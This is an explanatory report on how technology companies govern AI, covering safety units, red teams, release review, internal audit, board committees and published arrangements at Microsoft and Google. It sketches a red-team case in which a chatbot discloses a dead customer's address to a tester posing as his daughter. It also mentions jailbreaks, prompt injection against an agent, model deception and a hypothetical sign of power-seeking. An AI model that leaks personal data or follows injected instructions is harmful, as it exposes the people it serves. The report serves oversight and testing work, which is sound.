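# AI governance inside large technology companies: safety units, board risk committees and separate red teams

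## Product teams, safety units, red teams, release review and boards

AI governance inside a company means the people, rules and meetings that determine what AI it will build, what it must test before customers get it, and who may stop a release. Platform companies, AI developers (firms that train their own large models) and telecom operators all have some version of it. Job titles and powers differ between firms, but most versions draw on the same few bodies: a team that builds the product, a unit responsible for safety rules, people who attack the system on purpose, a group that reviews and approves releases, auditors, and a committee of the board of directors.

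Most of these practices predate AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teams to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy, and to Cold War simulations in which the RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security by having independent evaluators act as intruders against classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units to counter groupthink among its own planners.

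The committees and control functions owe more to banks. Their early history is unclear, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, finds a similar approach in a 1999 proposal from the Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors. The approach became widely popular only after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators investigated why banks had managed their risks so badly.

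### Who can do what to a release

A body inside a company can inform (report a fact), advise (recommend a course of action), require (order the builders to make a change) or veto (stop the release). A decision right is the formal power to approve, delay or stop a release. An outsider can learn more about a body from its decision rights than from its name.

| Body | What it is | What it can normally do |
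|---|---|---|
| Product team | The people who build and run a model or service, and whose bosses judge them on shipping it | Choose the design, make the fixes |
| Safety unit | A standing group that sets AI safety rules, advises on them or checks that others follow them | Advise; require or veto only where the company has granted that right |
| Red team | People whose task is to attack or misuse a system to find harmful or unintended behaviour | Inform |
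| Release review | The step at which named people decide whether a product ships, ships with changes or waits | Require, veto |
| Internal audit | A function that checks whether risk controls work and reports to the board | Inform the board, advise management |
| Board risk committee | Directors with a charter to oversee risk | Question executives, advise the full board |

The safety unit's row is the most loosely defined, because the same title could cover four people who write guidance that nobody has to read or a department that must approve every launch. The unit's reporting line also matters. This is the chain of managers who set its budget, pay and priorities and receive its findings. Separation means that different people, under different reporting lines, handle testing, rule-setting and release decisions.

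Banking has the most exact template for a board risk committee. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) calls for one at every bank whose failure could destabilize the financial system and strongly recommends one for other banks. Most members should be independent directors, including the chair, who should not chair the board or any other committee. The committee reviews the bank's risk policies at least once a year and advises the board on risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the bank agrees in advance to take. It also oversees the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk management, who reports breached risk limits and plans to correct them. A technology company can copy this whole structure and still leave AI out, because the committee has a duty to examine AI only if its charter covers it.

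### Red-teaming, routine evaluation and audit

Suppose a phone company builds a chatbot to answer customers' billing questions. There are several ways to check it, and people often mix up the names for them.

In a routine evaluation, engineers run a model on a fixed set of questions and score its answers. They can repeat the test to compare versions of the model, but they can't use it to find problems that nobody thought to include.

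Red teams search for flaws in AI systems. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) define a red team as one that simulates an adversary's attacks to help the defenders. They want AI red teams to adopt the formal rules of engagement that security testers use, which settle beforehand what the team may attack and how. Red teams typically produce a description of a failure and instructions for reproducing it. If a red team finds nothing, that is little evidence that the system has no flaws, because there may be some where the team didn't look.

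Red-teaming has no agreed definition beyond that. Majumdar and colleagues want it to question assumptions from the moment a product is proposed, not just attack the finished model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) treats it as a form of testing and evaluation whose main aim is to cover a system's whole "harm surface", but concedes that the practice has no coherent theory. Automation has made the definition less clear. When software generates the attacks and counts the successes, red-teaming looks much like a benchmark, a difficulty that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses. The two activities are also linked because engineers turn failures that testers find by hand into permanent questions in the routine evaluation.

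*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the standards that apply. An auditor of the phone company might never use the chatbot. If company policy requires a red-team test before every launch, the auditor asks for the test report and checks the date. The paper uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or an organisation, which would include red-teaming, so this report calls the fixed-question kind "routine" evaluation.

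In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of audit, which cover the model's behaviour, the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and governance, including safety committees, release gates and the routes by which staff escalate problems. At the end of 2025, they saw little evidence that assurance at the leading AI developers extended to governance. Outside assessors examined particular model capabilities and safeguards, as well as security certifications.

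In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a specific function that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually to its audit committee (Schuett 2024, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). Many writers on AI use the phrase more loosely, for any audit that a company's own staff carry out. A safety unit that reviews its own company's model is doing an internal audit only in this looser sense.

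### The Three Lines Model

The standard model of these roles comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which published it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". The IIA (2020) reissued it as the Three Lines Model, and the current version dates from 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. The first line delivers the product and manages the risks that come with it. Specialists in the second line support, monitor and challenge the first on risk. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board an independent view of the other two. The board sits above all three lines, and external auditors are outside them. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

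The three lines model leaves a good deal of latitude, so two companies can both claim to follow it and mean quite different things. In its 2020 text, the IIA treats the lines as roles, not departments, so one team, or even one person, may hold both first- and second-line duties. It also describes the second line as "never fully independent from management". Bank supervisors are stricter. The Basel Committee wants the risk and compliance functions to be independent of the business line, and bars internal auditors from helping to develop or run either function.

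The 2026 revision of the Three Lines Model still leaves room for interpretation. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure survives and that internal audit still takes no management decisions. The risk-management writer Norman Marks is less satisfied. The 2013 version listed examples of second-line functions, including security, quality and compliance, but the new one lists none. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, Marks points out that an information security department runs its own controls and also advises everyone else, which puts it in both the first and second lines. He also welcomes what he sees as a shift from "overseeing" the first line to supporting it, though the 2020 paper already used nearly the same words.

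The AI safety unit, like the security department, is hard to assign to one line, whereas the product team is plainly first line and internal audit plainly third. For legal departments, Schuett proposes a test: lawyers responsible for compliance belong to the first line, and those who only write opinions belong to the second. By that test, engineers who build the filter that blocks a chatbot's harmful answers do first-line work, and colleagues who challenge the product team's test results do second-line work, even if both report to the same head of safety. Schuett would generally not give second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, and adds that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

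A red team belongs to the first, second or third line depending on who commissions it. The product team can commission one as part of the first line, the safety unit as part of the second, and internal audit, as the third, to find out what the other two missed. Release review is best understood as a management decision made with second-line staff present. Internal auditors can't vote on releases and keep their role, because the IIA bars them from giving assurance on anything they were recently responsible for.

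AI companies often leave this unclear. Schuett found no sign in public information up to 2024 that the leading developers had adopted the model, and could not tell whether they had a central risk function.

### One chatbot from design to release

The phone company's chatbot will explain bills, look up a customer's account and change the tariff. The product manager writes the specification. The safety unit's rules require a red-team test and a release review for anything that handles personal data, and a lawyer advises on privacy law. Red teamers of the kind Majumdar and colleagues have in mind would already be involved, asking whether the chatbot needs account access at all.

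The product team tests the chatbot on 2,000 stored billing questions, and it answers 97 per cent correctly. The red team then gets a test copy and ten working days to test it. On the sixth day, a tester poses as a daughter sorting out her late father's contract, and the chatbot gives out his home address. The trick works in four of twenty tries.

The first way to lose a finding is that **nobody makes it**. The testers would have missed this one if they had worked for five days instead of six. The rules of engagement might have excluded the account lookup because the engineers hadn't finished it. Or the safety unit and the security department might each have assumed that the other would test it, which Schuett lists among the causes of gaps in risk coverage. Such a gap is likely where a model connects to ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues present a literature review of 99 papers on AI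 red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that are routine in security testing. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component.

The tester writes up the finding, with the steps, the success rate and a proposed severity of "high", and sends it to the red team's lead, the product manager and the safety unit. The finding can be lost at this stage if **nobody passes it on**, or if people pass on a weaker version. The lead folds it into a list of privacy issues. The product manager thinks the scenario is contrived and gets the severity lowered to "medium". The summary for the release review covers only the "high" items, so it omits the finding even though no one has lied. Schuett relays a related warning from research on the three lines that the second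 line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

If the finding gets through intact, the product manager can order a fix straight away, being responsible for both the product and its risks. The safety unit can order one if its rules allow; otherwise it recommends a fix and, if the manager refuses, takes the matter to the manager's boss. The red team cannot order a fix. Engineers will probably build defences around the model rather than patch it, because many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known cure, as Sinha and colleagues stress. In this case they make the account database withhold everything until the caller types in a code sent to the customer's phone. The red team then attacks the system again, including the new check.

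At the release review, the head of consumer products, the safety lead, a lawyer and someone from security go through the evaluation score, the findings and the retest. The head of consumer products, who holds the decision right, signs. If the code check needs three more weeks and the advertising starts on Monday, the head can wait, launch without the account lookup, or launch everything and put the fix on the list for the next version. With the last choice, the finding has reached the decision-maker, but nobody acts on it. That isn't always a failure, since Majumdar and colleagues accept that a company need not address every risk its red team identifies. A signed acceptance with a reason and a date at least leaves someone answerable, unlike an open ticket without an owner or a fix that nobody retests.

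The board hears about this late and in little detail. Once a quarter, the chief risk officer tells the risk committee that the company launched six AI products, closed eleven high-severity findings and accepted two. The directors will learn about the late father's address only if one of them asks what those two were. Some months later, internal audit checks the files of a few launches to confirm that every high-severity finding was retested before the signature. In Schuett's division of labour, the chief risk officer reports the level of risk, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. But if the product manager did get the address finding lowered to "medium", the officer's count of high-severity findings will be accurate without including it, and an auditor who samples only high-severity findings will miss it too.

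## The case for separating testing from rule-setting and release decisions

The phone company could lose the finding about the late father's address without anyone behaving badly. Advocates of separating testing from rule-setting and release decisions think such losses are predictable, because they result from what each employee earns a bonus for, has already endorsed, or can see. If that is right, a company can reduce the losses by changing who reports to whom. The argument has three premises, which don't all support the same change.

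### Why builders, rule-writers and deciders make poor testers

People rewarded for shipping a product search less carefully for reasons not to ship it and report fewer of those they find. Schuett applies this to the tests for dangerous capabilities that AI developers run while training a model. The researchers who build the model often run these tests too, and because they want to release it quickly, they may play down a worrying result, perhaps without realising it. Promises to pause raise the same problem. In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a frontier safety framework (a published policy on testing for severe risks) that committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would cost a developer so much that the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

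A wish to launch can bias test results even if nobody lies, because it can slightly influence each of the tester's judgments. The tester decides when to stop testing, whether four successes in twenty attempts count as a serious problem, and what to put at the top of the report.

Builders have reasons to be careful too. After Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, Alphabet's share price fell by 9 per cent, reducing its market value by $100 billion. But shareholders bear most of a loss like that, whereas the product manager takes the blame for a late launch. Schuett argues from incentives without measuring how much they distort testing. Evidence on that comes from other sources, including interviews with red teamers, an experiment with auditors and studies of banks.

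Testers who wrote the rules or advised on the fix would also be grading their own work. If the red teamer who got the address out of the chatbot had also proposed the fix, they would be testing their own idea in the retest. A safety unit that tests against its own rules has a similar problem, because it will look for breaches of those rules and is badly placed to notice what they leave out.

To keep people from assessing their own work, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require an independent third party to provide assurance for any other function that the head of internal audit temporarily runs, both during the assignment and for twelve months afterwards. Gomez and colleagues see the same danger in AI companies that recruit auditors from their own technical or safety teams, and recommend a cooling-off period. Self-review probably undermines a clean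 result more than a finding. Anyone can check a successful attack on a chatbot by repeating the steps, but when the same red teamer reports that the fix held up, readers have to trust that the attempt to break it was serious.

The remaining premise is that people who decide on a release should not control the evidence that reaches them. A head of consumer products who can choose which findings to hear may choose the ones that fit the launch date, and can later claim that nobody mentioned the others. Directors, by contrast, depend on executives. Non-executive directors work part-time, and Schuett warns that executives may tell them what they want to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the board has the legal duty to oversee risk but the executives have the information. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI, where directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman,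 in November 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett concedes that it is hard to tell whether an internal audit function would have changed anything.

### Four kinds of separation

A company can separate its red team by reporting line, by pay and budget, by task, or by giving it direct access to the board. It can easily do one of these without the others. A red team may report to the head of security, outside the product division, but still depend on the product division for funding. It may have its own budget and bonuses that don't depend on launches, but spend half its time writing the rules it tests against. It may only do testing, but report to a manager who is also responsible for the launch date. It may present to the board every year, but only after management has edited its findings.

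Each argument for separation calls for a different change. If the concern is that rewards distort how testers look for problems, the company has to change pay and budgets, and probably the reporting line too, since a boss can reward people in other ways. If the concern is that people review their own work, it has to divide the tasks among different people. Giving testers direct access to the board addresses the concern that executives filter evidence, but it doesn't help if a tester stopped looking for problems too soon.

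Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the board approves the internal audit function's budget and plan, authorises the appointment and removal of its head, and has a say in that person's pay. The board and the head of audit meet at least once a year without management present. The separation is incomplete, because the head often reports administratively to a member of management. The chief executive is preferred, since reporting at that level gives auditors the standing to challenge other managers. The arrangement fails if, for example, the head reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer runs.

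*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) sets out comparable conditions for red teams. Its red team tests the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy, such as forecast savings or a vendor's claims, rather than the model, but most of the conditions also apply to a team like the phone company's. Under these conditions, an independent board committee commissions the work and records its scope in the minutes, so that the strategy's owner cannot narrow it later. The team gets the business case, the contracts and the risk registers. Management may correct factual errors but may not "delete, soften, or rewrite findings", and it responds separately. The team presents its findings directly to the committee, and it has no role in carrying out the strategy and no financial interest in its continuation.

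By this standard, the product manager who got the address finding lowered from "high" to "medium" broke the rules. The manager could instead have written a response calling the scenario contrived, and the release reviewers would have read both the finding and the response. Janssen also regards a red team as compromised if it cannot report a refusal of access as a finding. Allowing such reports would be easy. Testers who never got to try the account lookup could put that on record, and the reviewers would know that "no high-severity findings" didn't cover the lookup.

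Janssen acknowledges that nobody has tested the design in a working company, and suggests an experiment in which boards review an AI strategy with and without the red team's report. Company documents often don't show how independent a given red team is. For example, one framework scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) mentions both in-house and outside red teamers but doesn't specify how independent the outsiders are.

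### When separation pays: an invented example

Suppose a model has a flaw serious enough that it ought to stop the release. It will do so only if somebody finds it, the finding reaches the people who decide, and they act on it. The chance of all this happening is

found × reported × acted on,

where "reported" means the chance that a flaw gets reported once someone has found it, and "acted on" the chance that the deciders act once they have the report. The figures below are invented. An embedded team works inside the product team and answers to its manager.

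| Arrangement | Found | Reported | Acted on | Flaw stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Separate team | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Separate team that managers ignore | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

The embedded team finds 80% of flaws because it knows the system, but only half of its findings reach the release review, which therefore sees 40% of all flaws. The separate team finds 60% and passes on 90% of those, so the review sees 54%. If managers listen to both teams equally, the separate team stops about a third more flaws.

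That advantage is easy to lose. If the embedded team reported a little over two-thirds of its findings instead of half, it would do better than the separate team. And if managers acted on fewer than 44 per cent of the separate team's reports, the company would do better to keep the testers embedded. This could easily happen, because people find it easier to dismiss a report from strangers in another department than one from a colleague whose work they know.

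Axon, a maker of police equipment, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. Nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. The members were independent enough to resign in public, but they could not stop the announcement.

Separate testing is useful when builders are withholding many findings. It does little good when managers hear the findings and launch anyway, unless the company also gives the testers the authority to decide on a launch or access to someone who has it.

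A cheaper option may be to keep the testers in the product team but have them enter every finding in a log that the product manager cannot edit and release reviewers read directly. If that raised their reporting rate to 0.9, the flaw would stop the release 43 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6), more often than with either team in the table. But testers might not report so freely while the product manager still sets their pay.

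A company could also run both teams. The embedded team gets the flaw to the review 40 per cent of the time and the separate team 54 per cent. If their failures were unrelated, at least one would do so 72 per cent of the time, and the flaw would stop the release in 43 per cent of cases. Both teams will tend to miss the same obscure flaws, so the true figures would be lower.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which covers the statistical models banks use to price loans and measure risk, puts something like this formula into words. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. Such challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Roughly, people need competence to find the flaw, the right incentives to report it, and influence to get others to act. The formula goes further and multiplies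 these qualities, so a great deal of one cannot make up for the near absence of another.

None of these calculations include the effect of false alarms. A separate team that reports nearly everything will also report things that don't matter, which takes up reviewers' time and wears down their patience.

### What an internal audit function would add

Schuett proposes that AI developers set up an internal audit function, the third line of the Three Lines Model. An internal auditor would ask how the developer chose its tests and which capabilities it left out, sit in on meetings where staff interpret the results, and challenge interpretations that look too convenient. Auditors could try to predict later test results from earlier ones to judge how far to trust the tests. They could also use interviews, meetings and documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in substance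 or complies only in form. If they doubted the company's security, they could commission an outside red team.

The other part of the case is that internal audit gives whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking behaviour in a model. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer. The engineer could go to internal audit, which can take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. In the terms of the invented example, internal audit mostly improves the reporting rate, and it does so for every testing team at once.

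Schuett names three drawbacks of internal audit. Audits create friction that can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and auditors who found fault with the methods might have added weeks or months. Senior managers can also informally capture the audit function, whatever its formal reporting lines. Few people know both AI and auditing, so companies would have to train auditors in AI or AI governance specialists in auditing. Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and suggests outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards as a partial remedy for capture. This judgement is reasonable but untested, since in 2024 no leading developer appeared to have an internal audit function that anyone could study.

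Gomez and colleagues discuss how to set up an audit function, starting with what it should examine. Auditing the model gives the most direct information about dangerous capabilities. It also costs the most, delays releases the most and goes out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods. Auditing governance costs little, and the results stay valid for longer, but a company can have excellent paperwork and poor controls. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Audits of the systems around the model fall between the two on cost and delay. They can establish whether staff would notice an attack that gets past the model's safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

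This matters for separation because a company can pass the lightest kind of audit without being safe. The auditors would discover that the phone company's product manager can talk down a severity rating only if they interviewed the testers or read the original reports.

### Outsiders know less and see less

The 0.6 in the table is a guess, but it reflects a serious objection to separation. Testers who don't work with the engineers don't know what the engineers changed recently or which component everyone is nervous about, so they may not know where to look.

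The objection is strongest against outside firms. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an audit function. An in-house team knows the company, can follow up on its own findings and works within the company's existing security, but outsiders may accuse it of "marking one's own homework". An external provider can start quickly and looks more independent, though less so if it also sells the company consultancy. It knows little about the developer's technology or safety culture, so it may struggle to tell controls that work from those that are only documented. In a mixed arrangement, an employee heads the function and brings in specialists for particular jobs, which Gomez and colleagues think gives a developer the most flexibility. Companies can also change arrangements over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with a provider,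 and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

Access is a separate problem from knowledge, and AI developers have an unusual excuse for refusing it. Anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model, so every additional person with access is a risk. Gomez and colleagues sort what an auditor might want into four types and consider what goes missing without each:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, carries little security risk, and without it an auditor can't even plan the work.
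- Procedural information describes how tests and safeguards are supposed to operate. An auditor who lacks it has only policy statements to go on.
- Operational information comes from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, and it is the only way to learn whether people do what the documents prescribe.
- Technical information includes weights, logs and test results. Without it, assurance about the model itself is impossible.

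Partial access can still be useful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous capabilities, and made recommendations from the documentation alone. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examined the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with limits on how much it could view and for how long. If a company refuses even partial access, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't see.

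Much of the objection that separate testers lack access to information applies to testers outside the company, not to in-house testers with a separate reporting line. An in-house red team that answers to the board can use the same laptops and see the same logs as the product team. It will still miss the product team's informal conversations, which may matter a lot for finding flaws.

### The case for embedded testing

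The invented example understates the value of embedded testers because it counts only flaws that stop a release, and most flaws don't need to stop one. A tester who sits next to an engineer can show them a problem, and the engineer can fix it that afternoon without a report, a severity rating or a meeting. In the example, the embedded team finds but does not report 40 per cent of flaws (0.8 × 0.5). If the engineers fix a quarter of those without a report, another 10 per cent of flaws never reach a customer. That brings the embedded team's total to 34 per cent, compared with the separate team's 32.

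Embedded testers can also start earlier. A team that first sees a chatbot two weeks before launch may conclude that the chatbot should never have had access to customer accounts. By then the engineers have built the feature and marketing has announced it. A team with a separate reporting line can start early too, but it usually serves several products, which have to wait their turn. *5.1.1 Independent Testing*, a set of study notes for software testers, lists such bottlenecks among the drawbacks of independence, along with slow feedback and an adversarial relationship with the developers.

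Auditors struggle to keep pace with model releases. According to Gomez and colleagues, major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen only once every three or four releases. Even a rapid review of a single issue takes six to eight weeks, about half the gap between models. Software can check access logs and similar records continuously, but somebody has to check the software. More frequent audits also take up more of the safety staff's time. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose auditing governance once a year, examining the fastest-changing risks more often and automating what can be automated.

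A subtler drawback, according to the study notes, is that developers "may lose a sense of responsibility for quality". If catching mistakes is another department's job, an engineer with a deadline has less reason to look for them. The Three Lines Model addresses this in principle by leaving the product team responsible for the risks it takes. In 2011 the Federal Reserve took a more practical approach, letting a model's developers do some of the checking themselves as long as an independent party reviewed their work critically and carried out further checks. The developers then have to find what mistakes they can before the reviewer does. This also preserves most of the embedded team's knowledge, though some of the work is done twice.

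American bank regulators have since moved further towards the embedded view. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance and stopped insisting on separation, which they had required for fifteen years. According to the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the quality of a model's validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) calls this a notable shift, because the earlier guidance went into detail on separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers.

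That is a real but limited argument against separation. The regulators cited supervisory experience and industry feedback, and Orrick describes complaints that examiners had applied the old text too rigidly, especially to small banks. The new guidance contains no finding that separate validators did worse work. The Federal Reserve still wants challengers to have enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made, and it mentions conflicting incentives between developers and validators as something for banks to manage. It also excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as too new and fast-moving.

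Engineers can quietly fix small flaws, such as a badly worded filter that takes an afternoon to repair. They can't quietly fix a flaw that requires a three-week delay, which is the kind a product manager has the strongest reason to play down. Embedded testers are probably the better choice for the many flaws that are easy to fix, and a separate team is worth funding for the few that would delay or stop a launch. A large platform company can afford both, but a company with one product and six testers may have to choose.

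### Directors who can understand the findings

Neither kind of team can make anyone act. Many proposals therefore call for reporting findings about the most serious risks to the board of directors. The obvious objection is that most directors wouldn't know how to interpret them.

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that US states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board. The committee would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety, recruited from universities, AI labs and the private sector. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and hold management to the framework. It could call on experts inside and outside the company.

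Their model is the audit committee of a listed company, which has at least one financial expert and oversees the accounts and internal audit. They also cite the committees on pay and board nominations, and present all three as existing legal requirements. The analogy is looser than they suggest, because the federal regulation they cite requires a company only to state whether it has these committees, not to create them. They acknowledge that start-ups have less money than listed companies and need all they can raise to build their models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

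The evidence that start-ups need such a committee comes mainly from OpenAI, where a non-profit board controlled a commercial company. Several safety researchers left, including the founders of Anthropic in 2020 and, in May 2024, the two leaders of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Fan and Nguyen infer that the two-part structure was ineffective. The departures suggest that safety staff lacked influence, but it is unclear whether three expert directors would have given them more. OpenAI's board already had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and when it did so, it reversed the decision within days after almost all the employees threatened to leave.

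Directors with more expertise may also be less independent. The people who understand AI safety best have often worked for the leading developers, own shares in them or hope to work for them. Fan and Nguyen describe the venture-capital world around these start-ups as a tight-knit community, and they suggest that the investors' trade association publish a list of candidates for the committees. A director from that list would understand a red team's report but might have friends at the company whose launch the report would delay.

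## How platform companies and AI developers say they are organised

An outsider can find out how far a company separates testing from rule-setting and release decisions by asking who red-teams its systems, whom those testers report to, who decides on a release and what the board sees. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver have published documents that answer some of these questions, and Naver's rival Kakao described its arrangements at a developer conference in October 2026. The comparison doesn't cover Meta, Amazon or Anthropic.

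All of this information comes from the companies' own descriptions of themselves. Microsoft writes that executives approve its most capable models, so outsiders know who decides, but not whether those executives have ever stopped a launch. The documents also leave a lot out. A red team may have an independent reporting line that nobody thought worth publishing, so an omission is only weak evidence that the company has no such arrangement.

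### Microsoft

Three groups test Microsoft's AI, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Product teams assess their own systems against the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. A central AI Red Team attacks new and high-impact systems, and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft also hires ten outside firms with general red-teaming skills, and eight outside firms and government institutes with knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

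Microsoft's account of its testing doesn't say who the AI Red Team reports to. In 2023 the company promised "independent red teaming before deployment" for all high-risk AI systems, which could mean independent of the product team or of the company. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers its most capable models, does specify that internal experts independent of the team developing the model decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so the developers can't choose their own evaluators or decide to have none.

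Two case studies in the transparency report show how the work is divided. One covers MAI-Image-1, a model that generates pictures. Its developers themselves identified explicit violence, nudity and harm to children as the main risks. They tested the model without safety filters, then with them, then against a collection of hostile prompts and a public benchmark. In a final check they noticed that the model could add children to a picture when the user hadn't asked for any, for example in a scene of people on a trampoline. They made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. This matches what defenders of embedded testing describe, because the people who found the problem could fix it. Separate assessment teams reviewed the results at each release checkpoint.

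Central staff had more say over Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for users. Microsoft put it through a Sensitive Uses review, which is for systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. The Sensitive Uses team worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, which included jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. The team building Cowork then ran its own evaluations of those risks. Microsoft reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives no figures.

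So central staff chose which risks to test for, and the builders measured them. This prevents the builders from leaving an awkward risk off the list, but they still decide how thoroughly to test for it and when to stop. The AI Red Team may also have attacked Cowork, but the results Microsoft describes come from the builders.

Microsoft's safety unit is the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists five functions for it, including setting company-wide policy and reviewing sensitive cases. The office therefore judges products under rules it wrote. In 2025 it started an Emerging Technologies programme as a partial remedy, to look for risks that no policy covers yet, such as risks from agents that operate a computer.

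Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, or about ten every working day, and more than 450 cases to the Sensitive Uses team. An employee answers a short set of factual questions about the product, and software then selects the requirements that apply. Microsoft has added quality checks, but how a product is reviewed still depends first on what its own team enters. In its account of these reviews, Microsoft doesn't say how many products reviewers delayed or refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the process is strict or a formality.

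Microsoft uses a different process for the most capable models, set out in its Frontier Governance Framework. Staff rate a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. If any rating is high or critical, they add safeguards and test again until it falls to medium or below. They then send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. In the recommendation, staff must state that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The executives or their delegates make the final decision. If nobody can find adequate safeguards, Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment.

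The executives also have to judge whether the staff tried in good faith to discover what the model can do. Writing down this duty is sensible because it makes the decision-makers answerable for the quality of the evidence as well as for the decision. It would be more convincing if Microsoft said who the delegates can be, because a delegate who also runs the product would be judging the good faith of their own staff.

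The Responsible AI Council sits above Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the council. Scott can get product divisions to act on its decisions, but the arrangement also puts one of the company's most senior AI executives in joint charge of overseeing AI.

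Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which provides "oversight and guidance". Microsoft describes no role for the committee in approving a release. The company says its Frontier Governance Framework is also subject to independent internal audit, which would be a third line of defence, but it doesn't say what the auditors have examined.

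Microsoft and OpenAI used to describe a joint review of models before release. In a 2023 statement to the UK government, Microsoft wrote that a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures dated from 2021, reviewed frontier models including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own review of the model inside each product, according to a passage quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*. The joint board does not appear in the 2026 framework or in the transparency report's description of release review, and it is unclear whether it still meets.

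### Google and Google DeepMind

Google divides red-teaming by type of risk. Its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of systems, such as advanced agents and a feature that gives the Gemini assistant access to a user's data. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) also described a dedicated red team for security and privacy.

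Specialists find more flaws in their own field, but some flaws involve two. In the phone company's case, the tester got the late father's address by telling the chatbot a story, a method a content team would try. The harm was a leak of personal data, which is the security team's responsibility. Unless someone has decided which team tests for that attack, each may leave it to the other.

Google doesn't say who these teams report to. In 2024 it wrote that red-teaming helps "to inform launch decisions", so the testers appear to have only advisory power.

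Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, approves model releases through its Launch Review forum, so the decision stays within the organisation that built the model. The Progress Report doesn't name the forum's members. A forum in which safety staff can block approval would be a real check, but Google's description would also fit one made up mostly of people who run model development.

Google reviews a model again when it puts the model into a product. Central risk experts and product-specific forums review these applications, which far outnumber the models. This second review matters because some flaws don't exist until a model is connected to other systems. A review of the language model alone could not have found the phone company's leak, because the model did not yet have access to customer accounts.

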